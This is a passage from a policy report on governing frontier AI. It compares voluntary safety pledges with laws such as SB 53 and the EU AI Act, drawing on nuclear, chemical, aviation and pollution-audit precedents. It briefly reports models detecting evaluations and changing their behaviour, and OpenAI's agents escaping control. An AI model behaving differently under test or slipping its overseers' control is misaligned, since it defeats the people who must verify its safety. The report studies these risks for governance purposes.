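- It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior role like that of a chief risk officer.

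The first two gaps make a framework hard to violate. If a company promises to delay a model that poses "unacceptable" risk but never defines "unacceptable", it can release almost any model and claim to have kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold the companies accountable.

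Like Wang and colleagues, SaferAI, which carried out the study, could not see what companies do in private. It also checked whether a framework contained a provision without judging how good the provision was, so a company gets credit for a threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's scores cover a policy from May 2025, so they predate its decision to drop its pledge to pause.

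### The 2026 grades

For the summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Only Meta's grade rose since the previous edition in December 2025, while OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell. Companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for preventing a catastrophe that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F.

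The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' standards, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give different evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and it also campaigns for slower AI development. Even so, some recommendations concern facts that anyone can check. The reviewers wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the company's internal safety advisers, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' approval.

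The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and Anthropic delayed its next model, although both had weakened their written promises to take such steps. A company's promises can therefore be a poor guide to what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious than their policies required, whereas xAI did not publish the test results it had promised.

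### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) sets out three conditions for accountability that help explain why some succeed. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost thinks the American regulator of medical devices meets all three conditions. Of the six arrangements in the paper, Rost considers AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, even though in practice they govern the most capable models. These are one researcher's ratings, but the three conditions also distinguish the chemical industry's experience from the nuclear industry's.

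In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety that every member had to adopt. At first, nobody from outside checked whether members followed them.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of the program with non-members, using factories' official reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Members did not cut pollution any faster, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argue that companies could join for the good reputation without doing the work, because the industry association did not punish those that didn't.

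Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. They used a statistical method meant to correct for the fact that dirtier companies might have had more reason to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

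However, the same two researchers found in a companion study that members had about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Members had more reason to follow the codes on accidents because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same logic, AI companies should be more likely to keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights, than promises that mainly protect other people.

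The nuclear industry had better results. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Joseph Rees (1994) called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because utilities believed that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

| | Responsible Care at first | The nuclear institute | AI companies in late 2026 |
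|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None | Expert teams visited every plant every year or two | A pilot at OpenAI, and auditors that each company chooses for itself |
| Peer pressure | Executives discussed progress, but nobody lost membership over poor results | Chief executives heard one another's plant ratings at a private meeting | Companies can read rivals' policies but do not inspect one another |
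| Insurance | No link to the codes | The utilities' own insurer took account of membership and ratings | No public sign of a link |
| Regulator | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could shut a plant down | No American agency licenses frontier models |

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these features worked together. The institute had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the utility's board that its top managers were to blame, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure helped to change the company's leadership, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

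Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The institute can't take all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

AI companies already share a fear similar to the utilities'. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash against them all, and the White House accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. But no organisation inspects every AI company by the same standard. The accord could be a start, since it commits its signatories to meet and develop such standards.

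Frontier AI companies also lack a financial reason to police one another. Under federal law, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other large reactor must help to pay, so one utility's carelessness could cost the others money. If frontier AI companies had to share the damages from one another's accidents in this way, Anthropic would have a reason to inspect xAI and to worry if xAI refused.

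Copying the institute would still be difficult. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could share their operating methods with each other without losing customers, and they could usually recover safety costs through regulated prices. AI companies compete directly and guard their training methods. Nuclear inspectors also knew much more about what makes a plant well run than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe.

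The nuclear institute kept its ratings confidential, which encouraged plant staff to be frank. Critics of AI companies usually want assessments published. Secrecy was easier to accept in the nuclear industry because a regulator with its own inspectors backed up the institute. Without such a regulator, publication is one of the few ways outsiders can learn whether an AI company has ignored its assessors.

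### The case for voluntary promises

Companies can make voluntary commitments much faster than governments can pass laws. The White House obtained its first commitments less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, while California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, more than two years after those commitments.

Companies can also try out an idea before legislators make it compulsory. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to its rivals. SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers then drew on these frameworks. Legislators could read a dozen of them before deciding what to require, and companies found it harder to argue that writing one was impossible.

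A promise also gives employees and journalists a standard to hold a company to. Because Altman had promised "employee-like access", Von Arx could point out that OpenAI's assessors would see less than he had said, instead of only arguing that they ought to see more. This works only if the promise is specific, because it is hard to show that a company has failed to be "robust".

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public checking. The 2026 accord falls short on precision because it calls for "robust internal controls" without defining them, and on public checking because a company can keep its auditor's report private. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public promise can give the impression of serious action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators who get that impression may see less need for a law.

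Public criticism can also make promises vaguer. Anthropic drew more criticism for dropping its pledge to pause than many companies did for never making one. A company that sees this may decide that "we may consider pausing" is safer than "we will pause". But companies sometimes have good reason to revise a promise, such as finding that a test doesn't measure the danger. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a record of each change and the reasons for it. xAI did not do this when its thresholds disappeared in August 2025, so readers don't know why they were removed.

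## Law compared with voluntary commitments

xAI could drop its capability thresholds without saying why because nobody outside the company had the right to demand an explanation. In January 2026 California's SB 53 gave the state that right. The law requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to give their reasons within 30 days when they make an important change. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can sue a company that breaks it.

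### How a legal duty changes the decision

Suppose Northlake, the invented AI company whose engineers threatened to resign, now earns $50 billion a year. A new safety test would delay its next model by six weeks. If Northlake runs the test alone, it loses $900 million, mostly because customers move to its rivals. If the law requires every company to run the test, rivals can't offer those customers a faster release, and Northlake loses only $200 million. The law therefore removes most of the cost of running the test, even before any company is fined.

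Northlake might still skip the test to save the $200 million. A fine of $1 million, which it earns in about ten minutes, wouldn't stop it. With a fine of 3% of its revenue, or $1.5 billion, skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were above 13%.

A legal duty also settles arguments inside the company. Directors of a Delaware company have wide freedom to weigh profit against other aims, but they may not knowingly break the law for profit. An executive who wants to run a test that the law requires can tell investors that the company has no choice, without persuading them that the danger is real.

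Amodei relies mainly on the point about rivals. He sees legislation as the only way to get every company to comply, according to UA.News.

### When companies keep their own promises

A regulator backed the nuclear industry's promises, but the chemical industry's promises at first had no such backing. Two industries are too few to show that this difference explains their different results. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the federal environmental regulator that they would police themselves.

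Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Steady inspection seems to make voluntary promises more reliable, and a promise extracted in a crisis may be less reliable than it looks. The finding about poor records suggests that voluntary promises work least well at the companies that most need restraint.

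The White House accord of September 2026 lacks that kind of inspection. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a reprint of an Associated Press article, points out that the government has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

Short and Toffel studied plants that had chosen to make a promise, so some difference the researchers could not measure may explain part of the pattern. Studies of inspectors and auditors have avoided this problem by using random selection.

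### Inspectors in California and auditors in Gujarat

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

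Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. An average inspection saved an estimated $355,000 in medical costs and lost pay over five years. There was no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a company's chance of survival.

Workplace safety inspections provide good evidence that enforcement can improve safety without visibly hurting a business. But delaying a frontier model costs far more than fitting a guard to a machine. Workplace injuries are also common enough for inspectors to see what causes them, while an AI inspector would have to look for the causes of a disaster that has not happened yet.

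The experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, is more directly relevant to AI. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to have an outside audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent staff who took their own measurements found that 59% did.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change these incentives for about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus.

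Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its power, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report.

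In late 2026, AI companies were closer to Gujarat's old system. OpenAI picked its four assessors, Anthropic was reportedly paying Accenture, and the White House accord let each company choose its auditor. A better arrangement would have every frontier company pay into a common fund. A public body would then appoint the auditors, pay them from the fund, and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

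Auditing AI companies this way would be harder than auditing factories in Gujarat. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the dust in a chimney, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Few organisations can do the work, and some have ties to the companies. A group such as METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, may care more about its reputation than a Gujarati auditor who needed next year's contract did. But a company that dislikes the group's findings can refuse to give it access again.

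### Boeing checks its own aircraft

A legal duty is also weak if the regulator lets the company do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the agency lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the review on its behalf, as Boeing employees did for the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time. Boeing wanted to assure airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. Two Boeing pilots gave misleading information about how MCAS worked to the FAA officials who set training requirements, and the software did not appear in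 the pilots' manuals.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

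Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey of these employees, which a whistleblower gave to Congress, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve such employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

The temptation to let companies certify their own products would be greater in AI, because companies know much more about their models than any government does. A regulator with a small staff could end up asking a company's own engineers to certify a model whose release date their bosses had already announced. The FAA's delay after the first crash is at least as worrying, because the agency could have grounded the aircraft without Boeing's permission and still waited too long.

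### The laws in force

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models. The main legal duties came from the European Union and American states.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
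| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency office receives reports, and its attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

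A fourth law, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

The European law is the strictest of the three in the table. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies had an extra two years, until August 2027, to make models they had released before August 2025 comply. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

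SB 53 has already led to one dispute over what a company's own framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. California is not known to have fined OpenAI over the complaint.

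Before SB 53, such a disagreement would have affected only OpenAI's reputation. Now a court might have to settle it, which gives companies a reason to write their frameworks clearly, but also to promise less in them.

The most serious case so far, California's lawsuit over OpenAI's loss of control of its agents, was only weeks old in early December. No frontier AI company is known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The EU had been able to impose such fines for only four months by then, so their absence is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

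### The federal effort to override state laws

State AI laws last only as long as the federal government doesn't block them. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws in 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that December creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

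A president cannot repeal a state law, but pressure may have contributed to Colorado's decision to weaken its AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May Colorado replaced its broad law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and no court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules.

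In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill while it was still before the legislature. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Opposition from a president of the legislators' own party is a likely explanation, though state bills fail for many reasons.

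Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

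After the elections, Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

If federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed, someone has to decide which law is stricter. A state might require companies to report break-ins within 24 hours, while the federal law gives them 72 hours but also covers near misses. Courts could spend years deciding whether the state can enforce its rule.

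The bill's prospects are also uncertain. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Even if the bill passed, Trump could veto it.

### Promises and laws side by side

| | Voluntary commitments | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The company, sometimes after talks with a government or with rivals | Legislators and regulators, although SB 53 lets each company write its own framework |
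| Who checks | The company or an assessor it chooses | A public body or an auditor it approves, although some laws rely on companies' own reports |
| What a breach costs | Bad publicity, and perhaps the loss of staff and customers | The same, plus fines, lawsuits or an order to withdraw the model |
| Who can change it | The company, at any time | A legislature, or a regulator or court within the limits of the law |
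| How fast it adapts | Days to months | Often years, or months where a regulator can update technical rules |
| How exposed it is to politics | Officials can press companies in private to change a promise | Elections and lobbying can change the law, and officials can enforce it selectively |

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly, but companies can also drop them quickly. Anthropic could publish the first safety framework in 2023 without waiting for a legislature, and it could drop its promise to pause just as easily in 2026. SB 53 combines some of the advantages of law and voluntary commitments, because a company can update its own framework quickly but must explain the change and follow the new version. How much the law demands still depends on how strict the company's framework is.

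### The case against regulation

Regulators can be very slow. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. Even a six-month review would be longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies, so each approved model might be out of date by the time it reached the public.

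Delaying a model's release can also make people less safe. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, according to HSF Kramer's *license to model emerging us rules impact global access to frontier ai* (2026). A regulator that withheld such a model from everyone would also delay the repairs. Anthropic addressed this by giving Mythos first to security firms, large technology companies and the government, and a law could allow the same.

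Rules written early may also address the wrong dangers. Amodei says he supported only disclosure laws until 2026 because detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shows how a regulator can adapt to AI and where it may struggle. Manufacturers can agree with the FDA in advance how a device's software may change, so they don't need new approval for each agreed update. Rost reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, but none that used generative AI, the kind that frontier companies make. Software that only reads X-rays is much easier to test than a model that can attempt almost any task.

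Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that smaller ones cannot. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that even if rules applied only to frontier companies, the incumbents would be able to write them and shut others out. Differences between state laws add to the burden. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

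Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

The $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws avoids most of the harm to start-ups. However, a small, well-funded company could train a dangerous model before it earned much revenue, and a company just below the threshold would have a reason to delay crossing it. A threshold based on training costs would avoid some of these problems.

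Trump's most frequent objection is that legal requirements would make the US lose ground to China. Repeated approvals could use up much of the American lead, and an authoritarian state might end up ahead without models becoming any safer. This objection is much stronger against long delays than against incident reporting or a two-week test.

Another objection is to political control of the regulator, which would remain a problem even if approval were quick and cheap. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The Commerce Department's treatment of Claude Fable 5 and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had already made this worry more than theoretical.

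### Who controls the American testing centre

President Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute, a small US federal body that tests frontier models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Oduro (2025) points out in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that its new mission included guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

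In April 2026, the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. The centre kept testing models for the government. The director's replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre had no permanent director in November.

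On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had carried a similar account from a White House official quoted by *The Information*. In that account, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

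The two accounts came from different kinds of sources, which makes it more likely that the White House was taking closer control. Neither shows that anyone changed a test result, but the centre had stopped publishing its results, so outsiders would have had no way to notice a change.

The change might also make the centre more effective. A White House official told *The Information* that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted it, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, twenty times the centre's budget.

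Closer control is reasonable for an office that advises the president but a poor choice for one that decides whether a company may release its product, especially if the company has criticised the president.

### Whether government should be able to block a model

Amodei first argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block models, using the FAA as his example. Qualified outsiders would have to test large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and protect against political favouritism.

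In November, Anthropic's CEO expanded his proposed government power to block models so that it also covered training and a company's internal use. A government agency, or an outside body that it licenses, would test and audit the models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under a clearly defined procedure, the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block one that reached a certain level of capability without meeting matching safety and security standards. The responsible agency could also extend the waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build its successor.

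A power to block releases has good precedents in the regulation of aircraft and medicines, and the EU can already order a company to withdraw a model. Companies have weakened their own promises because a cautious company would have to wait while its rivals carried on, and this power would solve that problem. Mowshowitz, who finds much else in the plan inadequate, strongly agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that can still be sued after passing the official tests has a reason to fix dangers they missed, rather than stopping there as it could with legal immunity.

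The tests will misclassify some models. Suppose that 1 in 20 frontier models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 200 models, the test would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and fail 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models that failed would be safe. A failed test is therefore a good reason to hold a model back for further testing, but not to ban it permanently. The one dangerous model that passed would need monitoring after its release.

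The test could also miss more than its makers expect. Rost warns that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Embedded evaluators who watch how a company uses a model day to day would help because they would not depend on a single test.

Blocking training is harder to justify than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A regulator would have to judge from the company's previous model, planned computing power and security. Security is the easiest of these to check in advance. Requiring a company to secure its computers before it trains a more valuable model would be much less speculative than restricting training based on a forecast of what the model might do. But a rule that applied only at release would miss dangers inside the company,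 such as those OpenAI's agents created during training and testing.

The Constitution would limit such a law without ruling it out. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or output, but that the government could still regulate them. They also warn that a licensing scheme would have to satisfy administrative law, under which courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the powers Congress granted. Those requirements would slow the regulator down, but they are also a company's main protection against being targeted for political reasons.

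The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 shows how a government can block a model without stated rules. Shortly before Anthropic released the model, Amodei had called for the government to be able to stop unsafe releases, according to HSF Kramer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic's newest models its first target. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release and under no stated rules.

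Under Amodei's plan, the department would have had to get an outside assessment of the model and follow a published procedure. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily under clear rules. Congress could add a deadline after which a block would end unless the agency had given its reasons to a judge. The judge could hear secret reasons in private.

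Legally required safety testing won't work if the president can dismiss the testers over an unwelcome result. The usual solution in the United States is an independent commission, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such commissions while their lawsuits continued. Licensing several private testing bodies would make interference harder, since an official would have to pressure more than one of them. Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors suggests that companies should not be allowed to choose which body tests them.

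Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would leave a regulator less discretion to abuse, but someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

Congress could begin by requiring tests and creating a temporary power to block releases. It could extend that power to training once a properly funded agency had shown it could use the power fairly. Congress would also have to limit the export powers that the Commerce Department used in June. Otherwise, an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could ignore it and issue another order like the one that shut down Fable 5.
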